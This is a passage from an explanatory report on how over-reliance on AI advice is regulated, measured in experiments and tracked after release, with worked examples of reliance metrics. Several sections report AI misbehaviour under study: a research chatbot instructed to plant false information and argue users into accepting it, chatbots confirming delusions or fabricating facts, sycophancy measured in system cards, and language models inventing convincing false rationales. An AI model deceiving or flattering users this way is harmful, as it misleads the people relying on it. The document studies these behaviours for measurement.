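2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to health care professionals.
4. It lets those professionals independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that the developer does not intend them to rely primarily on it.

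Criterion 4 is close to a legal test for over-reliance, although it concerns what the developer intends and makes possible, not what doctors do. The CITI Program, which provides research training, lists information that can help a tool meet the criterion. Clinicians should be able to see the tool's known limitations, the results of its clinical validation, and which data the developer used and whether they represent the intended patients. The output should also show missing or unusual inputs and the patient-specific factors behind the recommendation. The FDA is more likely to regulate a tool when clinicians can see less of how it reached its answer.

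Suppose the developer of the summary tool adds dose recommendations in two versions. The version for routine appointments shows the patient's weight and kidney function, the guideline it applied, and a note that the latest blood test is missing. The version for resuscitation shows only "Give 5 mg". Even if it linked to the same background information, reading that might take four minutes when the doctor has 30 seconds.

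Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software for time-critical decisions generally failed Criterion 3 and was automatically classified as a device. The 2026 guidance mostly drops that rule and makes urgency one factor under Criterion 4, together with how automated the software is. Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026* links the new factor to the FDA's concern that automation bias increases when clinicians have too little time to consider other information. The resuscitation tool is therefore still more likely to be a device, but its developer can now argue that it isn't one.

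The National Law Review found at least one passage in the new guidance, perhaps left in by oversight, under which time-critical software still fails Criterion 3. Chen (2026) reports that the FDA issued the guidance on 6 January and replaced it with a revised version on 29 January, so developers should check that they have the later one.

The FDA has also softened its position on software that gives a single recommendation instead of several options. It may choose not to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate, but according to the National Law Review, it does not explain how it will decide when that is the case. Marcoccia and colleagues suspected that a single decisive answer was part of what made AI advice risky in their film experiments. Still, the FDA has a reasonable case for the change, because listing bad treatments alongside the only sensible one would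 not help doctors much.

Software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers generally counts as a medical device, since the exclusion covers only tools for professionals. This makes sense given the risk of over-reliance, because patients can seldom judge whether a clinical guideline supports a dose.

The US approach gives developers a commercial reason to make recommendations easy to check. But software could satisfy Criterion 4 by displaying evidence that no doctor reads, and software that meets all four criteria falls outside the FDA's device rules. This problem may be worse with language models, which can generate a convincing but false basis for a wrong dose. A doctor can use the basis to check the recommendation only if it can be traced to something the model did not write, such as the original blood test.

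### System cards from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

Developers of general-purpose models also publish system cards or model cards, which describe a model's abilities, tests and risks. OpenAI's March 2023 system card for GPT-4 had a section on over-reliance, which described users trusting the model too much and failing to notice its mistakes. It warned that this could get worse as users grew used to the model. It advised companies building on GPT-4 to document the model's limitations and to tell their users to evaluate its output critically.

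OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to hedge when it was unsure, but it also reported that some of its early studies suggested this hedging could itself encourage over-reliance, because users came to trust the model's caution. This was a useful warning for product teams, but the card included no figure for how often people accepted wrong answers.

By 2025, model cards contained more measurements of related problems. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 reported how often the model made factual errors and how sycophantic it was. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 also assessed sycophancy, while Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro listed hallucination as a general limitation. These all concern what the model produces, not acceptance rates, which could differ greatly between two products built on the same model.

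A newer card measures over-reliance only if it reports how people responded to wrong answers. A statement that users should verify important information is a warning and doesn't measure over-reliance.

The developer of a general-purpose model can reasonably decline to publish a single overall acceptance rate, because the rate would differ between nurses, programmers and students doing homework. It could still publish results for a few common tasks and describe who took part. A hospital could not apply those results directly to its own staff, but it would learn whether a new model's mistakes are harder to spot than the old one's.

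### NIST's draft templates

Developers have no common format for this information. In July 2026 NIST published a first draft of one, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026). It is a "zero draft", a nearly complete proposal that NIST writes as a starting point for a standards organisation. The draft gives guidance on public documents about models and datasets, and lists fields that such a document should or could include.

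NIST's "zero draft" for AI documentation is still some way from being a standard. NIST accepted comments until 16 September and plans another revision, possibly the last. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) explains that NIST will then submit the revised draft to a standards organisation, which may change it further. Any resulting standard would be voluntary.

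The draft's scope limits how much it can do about over-reliance. NIST originally considered including documentation of whole AI systems, but its earlier outline of the draft, *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets* (2025), narrowed the subject to datasets and models. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, asked for clearer guidance on documenting systems in its comments on that outline, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*.

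Documenting only the model is easier because one company usually controls it and can describe it once for thousands of customers, whereas each product built on it has its own screens and users. But intended use and limitations are hard to describe for a model alone. Its developer might honestly write "intended for summarising text" and "may omit details". A hospital using a summarising product built on the model needs to know that the product omits allergies from scanned letters, that the hospital's doctors are supposed to check for them, and how many did so in a test.

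Even a model-level template could help with the last of these. It could include a field where the developer states whether it has tested how people respond to the model's mistakes and, if so, who took part, how much time they had and what share of the wrong outputs they accepted. A developer that had not run such a test would have to write "not tested", and the company building the summary tool would know before it started that it had to run the test itself.

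## How experiments measure over-reliance

A company that has to run its own test can borrow a design from older research on how people take advice. A person answers a question alone, sees the AI's answer, and then gives a final answer. The first answer shows what the person believed before the AI could influence them. Researchers need to know which of the AI's answers are wrong, so they use questions with known answers.

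### How far people move towards the advice

The simplest measure, agreement, is the share of final answers that match the AI's. It also counts people who would have given the same answer anyway. The switch fraction excludes them by including only cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's. It is the share of those cases in which the person then adopted the AI's answer.

When the answer is a number, people can also move part of the way. Researchers then calculate the weight of advice:

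weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) ÷ (advice − initial answer)

Suppose a doctor expects a patient to stay in hospital for 4 days, the AI predicts 10, and the doctor changes the estimate to 7. The weight the doctor gave the AI's prediction is (7 − 4) ÷ (10 − 4) = 0.5. It would be 0 if the doctor had ignored the prediction and 1 if the doctor had copied it.

The AI made the doctor's estimate worse if the patient goes home after 5 days, and better if the patient goes home after 9. The weight is 0.5 in both cases, so it measures how much influence the advice had, not whether it should have had any.

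The ratio can also take extreme values when the advice is close to the first estimate. A doctor who first estimates 9, is advised 10 and settles on 12 has a weight of 3. In a supplementary analysis, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) drops rounds where the gap is under five units, then sets remaining ratios below 0 to 0 and those above 1 to 1. This is sensible, but the result describes only cases where the person and the adviser clearly disagreed.

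The average weight people give to advice can also mislead. An average of 0.5 could come from a group in which half the people ignored the advice and half copied it. Himmelstein (2022) reanalysed three studies of advice-taking and found three clusters of weights in each, because some people choose between their own estimate and the advice, and others average the two.

### Two hundred predictions

Schemmer and colleagues measure reliance with two numbers that each run from 0 to 1. Relative AI reliance is the share of correct advice that people adopt when their first answer was wrong. Relative self-reliance is the share of wrong advice that people resist when their first answer was right.

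In an invented example, doctors make 200 yes-or-no predictions about whether a patient will be back in hospital within a month, and nobody changes an answer that the AI agrees with.

| Doctor's first answer | AI's answer | Decisions | What the doctors do | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 80 | 60 switch, 20 do not | 60 |
| Right | Wrong | 40 | 24 switch, 16 hold firm | 16 |
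| Right | Right | 60 | All keep their answer | 60 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 20 | All keep their answer | 0 |
| Total | | 200 | | 136 |

These decisions produce six different figures:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 164 ÷ 200 | 82% |
| Switch fraction | 84 ÷ 120 | 70% |
| Correct advice adopted when first wrong | 60 ÷ 80 | 0.75 |
| Wrong advice resisted when first right | 16 ÷ 40 | 0.40 |
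| Wrong outputs that doctors end up agreeing with | 44 ÷ 60 | 73% |
| Final accuracy | 136 ÷ 200 | 68% |

Agreement looks high partly because the doctors already agreed with the AI in 80 cases. The switch fraction excludes those cases but counts 60 switches to correct answers together with 24 switches to wrong ones. Another group could have the same switch fraction by switching to all 80 correct answers and only four wrong ones, which would give it a final accuracy of 88 percent.

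Schemmer's two measures would separate the two groups, as long as a researcher reports both. Doctors who never changed their minds would score 0 for adopting correct advice and a perfect 1 for resisting wrong advice. If the doctors had switched in a random 70 percent of the disagreements, they would have scored about 0.70 for adopting correct advice and 0.30 for resisting wrong advice. Their actual scores of 0.75 and 0.40 are only slightly better than chance, so they had some ability to tell good advice from bad, but not much.

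A hospital's risk register should use the 73 percent acceptance rate for wrong output, because a wrong prediction harms the patient whether or not the doctor would have made it alone. But that rate overstates the AI's effect. In 20 of the 44 cases where doctors accepted wrong output, the doctor was already wrong before seeing it. In the other 24, the doctor changed a correct prediction to a wrong one because of the AI. A team that wants to know how much harm its product adds should count only those 24 cases.

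The doctors' final accuracy was 50 percent alone and 68 percent with the AI, while the AI alone was right 70 percent of the time. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate at the level of a whole task only if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. The doctors improved with the AI but did not meet this standard. To beat the AI, they had to resist wrong advice more often than they rejected correct advice. They resisted wrong advice 16 times and rejected correct advice 20 times, so they gave four fewer correct answers than the AI alone.

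Researchers do not agree on which of these measures to use. Raees and Papangelis found three main views in the literature and little research on whether any of them is valid across different fields. A person who starts out wrong and switches to correct advice shows "appropriate reliance" under one view, "correct AI reliance" under another and "beneficial over-reliance" under the third. A published rate copied into a risk register can therefore be misread unless someone checks what was counted.

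### What the two measures show in real experiments

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was normally right 86 percent of the time, but the researchers chose 16 reviews for each participant so that it was right on exactly half. Participants who saw only the AI's verdict adopted 30 percent of correct advice when their first answer was wrong, and resisted 72 percent of wrong advice when their first answer was right.

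These participants resisted 72 percent of the wrong advice and followed the other 28 percent, but they also followed only 30 percent of the correct advice. They seldom changed their minds, and did so about equally often whether the AI was right or wrong. This is a simpler explanation for the 72 percent, which Schemmer and colleagues take as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. Participants who also saw which words had influenced the AI did a little better, following 39 percent of correct advice and 31 percent of wrong advice.

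Other experiments show why one combined score isn't enough. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples made people better at adopting correct advice than explanations without them, but worse at resisting wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points. Yet people overrode wrong advice in 40.0 percent of cases without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that could easily be chance. A product team that saw only the overall rate might have believed that it had reduced over-reliance. (A later section covers whether explanations and other remedies work.)

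The two measures are hard to compare across groups. Experts' first answers are wrong less often than novices', and presumably on harder questions. If experts adopt correct advice less often than novices, they may be more stubborn, or they may just have faced cases where good advice was harder to recognise.

### Trusting too much, or trusting in the wrong cases

The invented figures seem to support opposite remedies. Perhaps the doctors should have followed the AI more, because they did worse than it did alone, or perhaps less, because they ended up agreeing with 73 percent of its wrong outputs. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point to the same contradiction in published experiments. They argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance confuses two problems: following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and following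 it about the right number of times but in the wrong cases.

To separate these problems, they compare real people with an imaginary decision-maker who makes the best use of the available information. This ideal doctor sees the patient's notes, the real doctor's first answer and the AI's answer, then chooses between the two answers.

Suppose the AI is good with typed notes and bad with handwritten ones. The 120 disagreements might divide like this:

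| Patient's notes | Disagreements | AI right | Doctor right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 90 | 75 | 15 |
| Handwritten | 30 | 5 | 25 |

The ideal doctor follows the AI on typed notes and keeps their first answer on handwritten ones. That gives 75 + 25 correct answers, plus the 60 where both were right, for a total of 160. Guo and colleagues call this the rational benchmark. The rational baseline is the score from always following whichever of the two is better overall, which here is the AI, with 140. The difference of 20 correct answers is the most that doctors and the AI could gain by working together.

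Guo and colleagues define a person's reliance level as the share of their disagreements with the AI in which they go with its answer. The ideal doctor's level is 90 out of 120, or 75 percent. The real doctors' level is 70 percent, so by this definition they *under*-rely on the AI, even though they switched to 24 wrong answers.

The last step is to ask how well the ideal doctor would do at the real doctors' reliance level. Following the AI in 84 typed cases gives 70 correct answers on average. Keeping the first answer in the other six typed cases gives one more, and keeping it in the handwritten cases gives 25. With the 60 shared correct answers, the total is 156. The two losses are then:

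reliance loss = (160 − 156) ÷ 20 = 0.2

discrimination loss = (156 − 136) ÷ 20 = 1.0

The doctors lost four correct answers by following the AI slightly too rarely, and 20 by following it in the wrong cases. The losses add up to more than 1 because the doctors did worse than the baseline. A general warning to distrust the AI would have increased the smaller loss and might not have reduced the larger one. The hospital would do better to mark the handwritten records.

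Even the ideal doctor switches to 15 wrong answers, because the typed notes don't show which answers the AI got wrong. A target of zero accepted errors would therefore be unreachable with this tool.

It is hard in practice to decide what an ideal person could have known. If the researchers assume that the ideal doctor spots every AI mistake, the benchmark rises to 180, the ideal reliance level falls to 67 percent, and the same real doctors now *over*-rely. The main conclusion still holds in this example, because trusting the AI in the wrong cases accounts for 40 of the 44 lost answers. Guo and colleagues used this generous assumption for their main results because every text in the data is different, so they could not directly count how often the AI fails on similar texts. They then confirmed the conclusions by grouping similar cases.

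They applied the framework to three earlier experiments. In one, Bansal and colleagues gave people AI help with multiple-choice questions from the US law school admission test, and suspected that over-reliance was the reason explanations had not improved results. The reanalysis found that people did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but that this barely hurt their performance. Nearly all of the shortfall from ideal performance came from accepting the AI's advice on the wrong questions. In Lai and Tan's study of hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even ideally combining their judgments with the AI's would have improved little on the AI alone. That experiment could hardly have shown people and AI doing better together, whatever the interface.

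Guo and colleagues score results by payoff, so a team can weight a missed heart attack more heavily than an unnecessary phone call, whereas Schemmer's measures weight the two equally. But Guo's framework also assumes that the final answer is either the person's or the AI's, which excludes the doctor who settles on 7 days.

### How the experiment changes the behaviour

Asking participants to answer before they see the AI's advice makes them think about the question first. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that this may reduce over-reliance, or may make people cling to their first answer. The third experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed gives some evidence of an effect. Participants predicted whether defendants would be arrested again, and those who answered before seeing the AI's prediction had a lower reliance loss than those who saw it straight away, although they were slightly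 worse at telling good advice from bad.

If a product shows its answer at once, a test that asks people for a first answer may make the product look safer than it is. A test can avoid asking for a first answer by comparing two groups, as Marcoccia and colleagues did with their film questions. One group works without AI and the other sees the AI's answer immediately. In the invented example, people without AI would give the wrong answer in 20 of the 60 cases where the AI is wrong. If people with AI did so in 44 cases, the AI would have added 24 wrong answers. If seeing the answer at once made people less careful, they would give more than 44 wrong answers, and the test would detect the increase.

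As a result, the researchers can't tell which people changed their minds, so they can't calculate Schemmer's two measures. Schemmer and colleagues suggest training a model on unaided answers to estimate what each person would have said without help, though they consider this an approximation too.

Sample size is a more ordinary problem. Of the 200 predictions, only 40 show whether doctors resist wrong advice when they were right at first. The true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 26 and 55 percent, even if every decision were independent. Researchers usually get enough wrong outputs by making the AI wrong unusually often, so their results describe people who meet far more errors than they would at work, and who may never find out that they are errors. (Schemmer's participants got feedback on two practice reviews and none on the 16 that counted.)

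### Conversations and drafts

A charity manager who spends an hour writing a grant application with a chatbot never gives a first answer before seeing its suggestions. The chatbot suggests an aim for the project, the manager asks about costs, and the chatbot's reply depends on the aim it suggested earlier. The finished application contains a hundred claims, and the manager could not say where half of them came from.

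Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the standard measures fail here. These measures require a single moment when a person accepts or rejects advice, but in a conversation influence builds up over many turns. They also require an answer that is either right or wrong, but the manager may keep the chatbot's budget and reject its timetable. A chatbot may also argue for both sides of a question. If the manager accepts one of its arguments and then decides the other way, it is unclear whether the manager relied on the chatbot.

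One proposal is to compare the chatbot's text with the final document, by counting the edits or by scoring how similar the meaning is. This takes little effort and works for any kind of writing, but it measures how much text people kept and gives little indication of whether they should have kept it. A doctor who corrects "50 mg" to "5 mg" in a long summary makes one small edit that may save a life, yet would look more reliant than a doctor who rewrites every sentence and leaves the wrong dose in place. Someone who checks a draft line by line, finds no errors and changes nothing would look completely reliant.

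Researchers studying factual text would do better to split the output into separate claims and record which ones the user accepts. Ibrahim and colleagues list this measure as "component-level acceptance". If researchers know which claims are false, they can calculate the acceptance rate of wrong output by counting claims instead of whole answers. This method takes more work, and two researchers may disagree about where one claim ends and the next begins. It also misses harm from omissions unless somebody lists what the output should have contained.

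Another proposal is to plant errors in outputs and plot how often people rely on the outputs against how often those outputs are correct. If people rely on correct and incorrect claims equally often, the line is flat. This method suits long answers because researchers can plant several errors in each one.

Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest tracking whether people verify output, for example by clicking on its sources. This could reveal a risk before any error occurs, although a click shows only that somebody opened a page. Researchers would also have to choose carefully which clicks to count. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who used the underlying evidence reported relying on the AI less, while people who used its explanations reported relying on it more. A count that combined the two could hide this difference.

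Where there is no correct answer, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that "overreliance" could mean relying on the model and not achieving the desired result. This is the weakest of the proposals as it stands. Under this definition, the manager has over-relied if an excellent application fails because the foundation has run out of money, but has relied appropriately if an application containing a false statistic wins. Their definition of under-reliance avoids part of this problem because it applies only when relying on the model would have brought success. The definition of over-reliance needs a matching condition, that the person would have succeeded by relying on the model less. Researchers could test that by comparing people who have the chatbot with people who don't.

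When someone asks a chatbot whether to leave a marriage, researchers may only be able to measure outcomes. Months later, they could survey people who took such advice and similar people who did not, and compare whether they are glad about what they decided. The results would provide little evidence about any one decision.

### Signs of over-reliance on the screen

Developers cannot plant errors in users' real work to see who notices, so it would be useful to recognise signs of over-reliance in users' behaviour. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) looked for such signs. The study recorded the clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pauses of 77 people from two universities, with an average age of 22, while they worked with a chatbot built on GPT-4. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to give false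 information and to defend it if anyone objected.

Each participant did three kinds of task, with 15 minutes for each attempt:

- **Survival quiz.** Participants ranked 15 items by their usefulness on the moon or in a desert, once with the chatbot and once without. The chatbot defended a wrong ranking. The over-reliance score was the difference between a participant's results with and without it, rescaled against the other participants.
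- **Article summary.** Participants summarised a 700-word article about sneezing. The chatbot's version contained 11 errors, and the score was the share of them that survived in the final summary.
- **Trip planning.** Participants planned a visit to Copenhagen and could search the web. The chatbot offered 20 false details, such as wrong admission prices, and the score was the share that survived in the plan.

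After discarding incomplete recordings, Liu and colleagues had 60 to 70 for each task. They cut these into overlapping segments of 10 to 60 seconds and used software to group similar segments. They then compared the groups' over-reliance scores and described five patterns.

| Pattern | Task | With high over-reliance | With low over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting | Trip | Five or six copy or paste actions a minute, often of whole paragraphs | One to three a minute, sometimes followed by edits |
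| Reading the task first | Summary, trip | Did not appear | Scrolled through the task at the start, without the chatbot |
| Going back to the chatbot | Quiz | Looked at its answer again for each item | Read its answer, then ranked the items alone |
| Finding and editing text | Summary | Scrolled quickly, then copied or pasted a long passage | Made small changes in particular places |
| Hesitating before a question | Quiz | Paused, then typed and deleted text before asking | Did not appear |

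Participants who hesitated had noticed that something might be wrong. Some asked good questions, such as "But there is no air on the moon?" But they then accepted the chatbot's reply. One participant wrote, "I discussed with it the reasons for my disagreement, and it convinced me." Hesitation is therefore poor evidence that a user is checking properly. However, the researchers had told the chatbot never to back down. If it had admitted its mistake, the same hesitation might have been a good sign.

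The link between the patterns and over-reliance is suggestive at best. The software found 154 groups of similar segments. Liu and colleagues kept the 54 whose scores were reasonably consistent between two parts of the data, and 18 of those had significantly high or low over-reliance. They do not report correlations for the five patterns, and say they have too little data to build a model that predicts over-reliance.

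Some patterns also come from very few people. The hesitation pattern appeared in nine participants, and the high over-reliance version of going back to the chatbot appeared in seven. A single 15-minute recording produces almost 900 overlapping ten-second segments, so what looks like a lot of data can come from one person. Each segment also gets the participant's score for the whole task, so a careful first minute and a careless last minute count as equally reliant.

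The setting may also have encouraged the behaviour. Liu and colleagues told participants to use the chatbot and warned them that they might earn less if they did not take the experiment seriously. The researchers set the difficulty so that participants would need the chatbot's help to finish in time. They acknowledge that some participants may have copied text to save time.

More importantly, the chatbot was designed to give false information in every task where people used it. Anyone who pasted a paragraph about Copenhagen was likely to paste a false price with it, so heavy copying was almost bound to produce a high score. If the prices had been right, the same copying would have been an efficient way to plan a trip. The patterns may therefore identify people who rely on a chatbot a lot, whether or not they should. To test this, researchers could give half the participants a chatbot without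 planted errors. If those who copied most from the accurate chatbot produced the best travel plans, a warning triggered by copying would interrupt people who were using it well.

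## How reliance is tracked after release

After release, a developer can observe people doing their own work, and far more of them than any experiment could recruit. But experimenters know which outputs are wrong, whereas the developer of the hospital summary tool usually can't tell which of last month's 10,000 summaries left out an allergy.

### What a product's logs show

Logs are automatic records of what people do in a product. The summary tool's logs might show whether a doctor accepted a summary without edits, opened a source, asked a follow-up question or corrected the patient's file later. They might also include the edit distance, the number of characters someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn the AI's text into the final version.

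Each of these signals means something different depending on whether the summary was right:

| What the log records | If the summary was right | If the summary was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted without edits | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
| Large edit distance | A matter of style, or a new mistake | The doctor may have fixed the error, or only the wording around it |
| Source opened | A check that found nothing | A check that may have missed the error |
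| Follow-up question | Ordinary curiosity | Doubt, which the next answer may remove |
| File corrected later | The patient's condition changed | Somebody found the error after the doctor had accepted it |

Suppose the share of summaries that doctors accept without edits rises from 85 to 92 percent after an upgrade. Doctors may be checking less, or the new model's summaries may need fewer edits. The developer can't tell which without finding out how many of the unedited summaries were wrong.

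Time stamps are more informative in extreme cases. A doctor who accepts a correct 600-word summary after four seconds would probably accept a wrong one too, even though accepting the correct one is not over-reliance.

Later corrections are the best of these signals because they give some evidence of whether the output was right. If a doctor adds a penicillin allergy to the file two days after accepting a summary that omitted it, the summary was probably wrong. But corrections only capture errors that somebody noticed, so a hospital where nobody checks the summaries would have very few corrections and would appear to be doing well.

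Low click rates on sources can make users look more careless than they are. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) describes a user study in which click rates stayed below 25 percent on every chatbot platform and were about 12 percent on ChatGPT, while satisfaction remained high. However, people can check an answer without clicking the chatbot's links. Participants in *The Decision to Verify* (2026) answered six questions and mostly checked them against sources outside the chatbot. Eighty-two people did so for all six, and 63 never did. A log of clicks on the chatbot's links would have missed this checking.

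Asking users how often they verify answers doesn't help much in tracking reliance. In a survey reported in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 94.7 percent of respondents said they verified chatbot answers some of the time, 39 people said never and 14 said always. "Some of the time" could mean checking anywhere from one answer in fifty to forty-nine in fifty.

### Auditing a sample of outputs

A developer can audit a sample of outputs to find out which were wrong. Reviewers check each sampled summary against the patient's record and decide whether the summary is correct, without knowing what the doctor did with it. The team then looks up the doctor's decision in the logs.

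The sample has to come from all summaries. If reviewers looked only at accepted ones, they could estimate how many of those were wrong, but not how many wrong summaries doctors had rejected, so they couldn't calculate the share of wrong summaries that doctors accept.

Audits take many hours when errors are rare. In the hypothetical hospital, 2 percent of summaries are wrong and each summary takes six minutes to review. A sample of 500 would take 50 hours and contain about ten wrong summaries. If doctors had accepted six of those ten, the true acceptance rate for wrong summaries could plausibly be from about 30 to 80 percent. Finding 100 wrong summaries would take about 5,000 reviews, or 500 hours.

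The team can save time by sampling where it expects errors. Suppose half of the 200 monthly errors occur in 1,000 summaries of records with scanned letters. If the team reviewed 500 of those summaries, it would find about 50 errors in the same 50 hours. The result would apply only to records with scanned letters, but those probably matter most.

An audit also creates a duty to act. If a reviewer discovers that a doctor accepted a summary that omitted a serious allergy, somebody has to warn the doctor immediately. That requires a way to trace the summary back to the patient, so the developer can't protect privacy by auditing anonymous copies. One solution is for the hospital to do the review and send the developer only the totals.

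### Planted errors and private conversations

A team could more easily get wrong outputs to study by planting them, as experimenters do. In live medical work, this would mean giving a doctor a false summary of a real patient. Even if the tool revealed the error as soon as the doctor clicked "Accept", the doctor might already have phoned the ward with an instruction based on it.

Testing whether doctors catch errors planted in AI output is safer with the records of patients who have gone home, or with invented patients in a training session. The doctors should agree to take part and learn afterwards which errors were planted. Doctors who are told in advance that there will be errors look harder, so the test probably underestimates how many they would miss at work. Live tests are easier to justify for a low-stakes product, although users who later learn that the developer lied to them may stop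 trusting correct output.

A hospital that can see each doctor's acceptance rate could also use it in disciplinary decisions, and doctors could respond by making pointless edits to look careful. Reporting results by ward or type of record instead would remove some of that incentive and still show where the tool causes trouble.

Chatbot conversations can contain private medical, legal and family information. Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying these conversations, uses language models to label each one and group similar ones, so that researchers see statistics and group summaries instead of transcripts. This protects users' privacy, but a researcher who sees that 2,000 people asked about contracts can't check from the summary whether the advice any one of them received was right.

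### What large studies of conversations have found

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 489,283 pairs of chatbot answers and users' next messages. The conversations came from two public collections, one of chats that people had shared online and one of ChatGPT conversations that users had agreed to contribute. A language model sorted the replies:

- **Accepting** meant carrying on without a visible check or objection.
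- **Checking** meant asking for evidence or confirmation, as in "What is your source?"
- **Challenging** meant disputing the answer or proposing a different one.

In 368,644 of the pairs, the user was responding to a checkable claim or recommendation. Users checked or challenged 28.7 percent of these and accepted the rest. One human reviewer looked at 200 replies labeled "checking" and 200 labeled "challenging", and agreed with 89 percent of the first group of labels and 92 percent of the second.

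Biswas and Lin's 71 percent figure is not a rate of over-reliance on chatbots, because they did not test whether the answers were correct and would count a user who silently looked something up and then moved on as accepting. The study also leaves out answers that nobody replied to. This excludes the last answer in a conversation, which is often the one a person uses, so the data may be missing many of the most important decisions.

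Users may also have had little to inspect. In 31.9 percent of the relevant answers, the chatbot appealed to research, experts or some other outside authority, but only 1.33 percent contained a written web address. (The collections don't always preserve the source links that users saw.)

Users are somewhat less likely to use AI output unmodified when the stakes are higher. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, analysed 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from April and May 2026, using data from Anthropic. A model rated each task on a scale from "ephemeral", meaning private and easily reversed, to "high stakes", meaning irreversible or with major public, financial or legal effects. It also labelled what the user mainly did with the output. Use without modification fell from 21 percent of ephemeral conversations to 13 percent of high-stakes ones. Reworking the output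 was the most common behaviour at every level, accounting for 46 to 60 percent of conversations.

This is mildly encouraging, and Shao and colleagues note that the true share of unmodified use is probably lower because people may edit the text after leaving the chat. But people can rework a text without checking it. Someone could rewrite a contract in a friendlier tone and keep a clause that has no legal effect. The labels are also uncertain. For each label, the researchers tested the model on ten conversations. Its labels initially matched theirs 56 percent of the time, and they revised its instructions until all ten matched. They report no accuracy figure for conversations they had not used to write the instructions.

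### Handing judgement to a chatbot

Neither study separates sensible requests for help from decisions the user should have made themselves. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to doing so, using Clio to study 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and Anthropic's models did the labelling.

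A model rated each conversation from none to severe for "disempowerment potential", meaning the risk that the conversation would distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. For conversations rated moderate or severe, the model also checked for signs that the distortion had happened, such as a user expressing regret or acting on a false belief.

| Type | What "severe" means | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
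|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI confirms delusions or gives fabricated information | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgement distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the AI | 0.01–0.076% | None found |
| Action distortion | The user leaves many decisions in different areas of life to the AI | 0.01–0.076% | 0.018% |

Reality distortion overlaps with accepting wrong output, and the other two types overlap with inappropriate delegation. In one group of about 50 cases, people sent partners, relatives or love interests messages that the AI had drafted or coached them to write, and then regretted it. "I should have listened to my own intuition" was a typical reaction.

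These rates are low, but many people use chatbots. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. Rates also vary widely by subject. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1 percent of those about software development, which made up around 40 percent of use.

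Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual distortion are probably a lower bound, because people who regret following advice may never tell the chatbot. That is plausible, but labelling errors could also make the figures too high. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 percent of the time, but on a four-level scale this counts "moderate" as a match for "severe". Because the events are so rare, even a few false alarms could greatly inflate the rate. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05 percent.

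To study trends over time, the researchers had to use conversations that people had rated with a thumbs up or down, because Anthropic keeps ordinary ones only for a limited period. In more than 500,000 of these rated conversations, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not determine why, but users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have begun leaving ratings.

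Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did conversations in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. A product team that treats good ratings as evidence of appropriate reliance could therefore be rewarding over-reliance.

### What incident reports can and cannot count

Incident reports begin with harm that somebody noticed. Ibrahim and colleagues used three language models, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to classify 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database from their titles and descriptions alone. All three labelled 147 of the entries, or 11 percent, as over-reliance. The instructions for the models included cases where people trusted an AI without adequate checking or where a lack of human supervision led to harm, and excluded scams, deepfakes and AI errors in which human trust played no part.

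One of the researchers then labelled 100 incidents without seeing the models' labels. The two sets of labels matched on 78 incidents. Cohen's kappa was 0.528, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The researcher agreed with about 70 percent of the models' over-reliance labels.

The models also missed cases, perhaps many. The reported percentages imply that the models labelled 37 of the 100 incidents as over-reliance and that the human found 11 more among the other 63. (The description of the sample gives 50 of each, which does not fit these figures.) If the same pattern held across the whole database, about 100 of the 147 labels would be right and the models would have missed about 200 other cases. This is a rough calculation from a small sample and one person's judgement, but it suggests the 11 percent figure could be far too low.

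Ibrahim and colleagues consider the labels good enough to describe the rise in over-reliance incidents since 2015. They caution against stronger claims, such as comparisons of rates between categories, without more validation.

Even perfect labels would not give a rate of harm. The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = uses of AI × chance of harm per use × chance that someone reports the harm

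If reports of harm double, people may be using AI twice as much, each use may be twice as dangerous, or journalists may be twice as interested. A developer could count uses of its own product, but it still wouldn't know how likely a harm is to be reported, which varies with the type of harm. For example, a lawyer who cites an invented case in open court has a good chance of appearing in the news, but a doctor who orders an unnecessary blood test because of a bad AI summary is very unlikely to.

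### Invented citations in court

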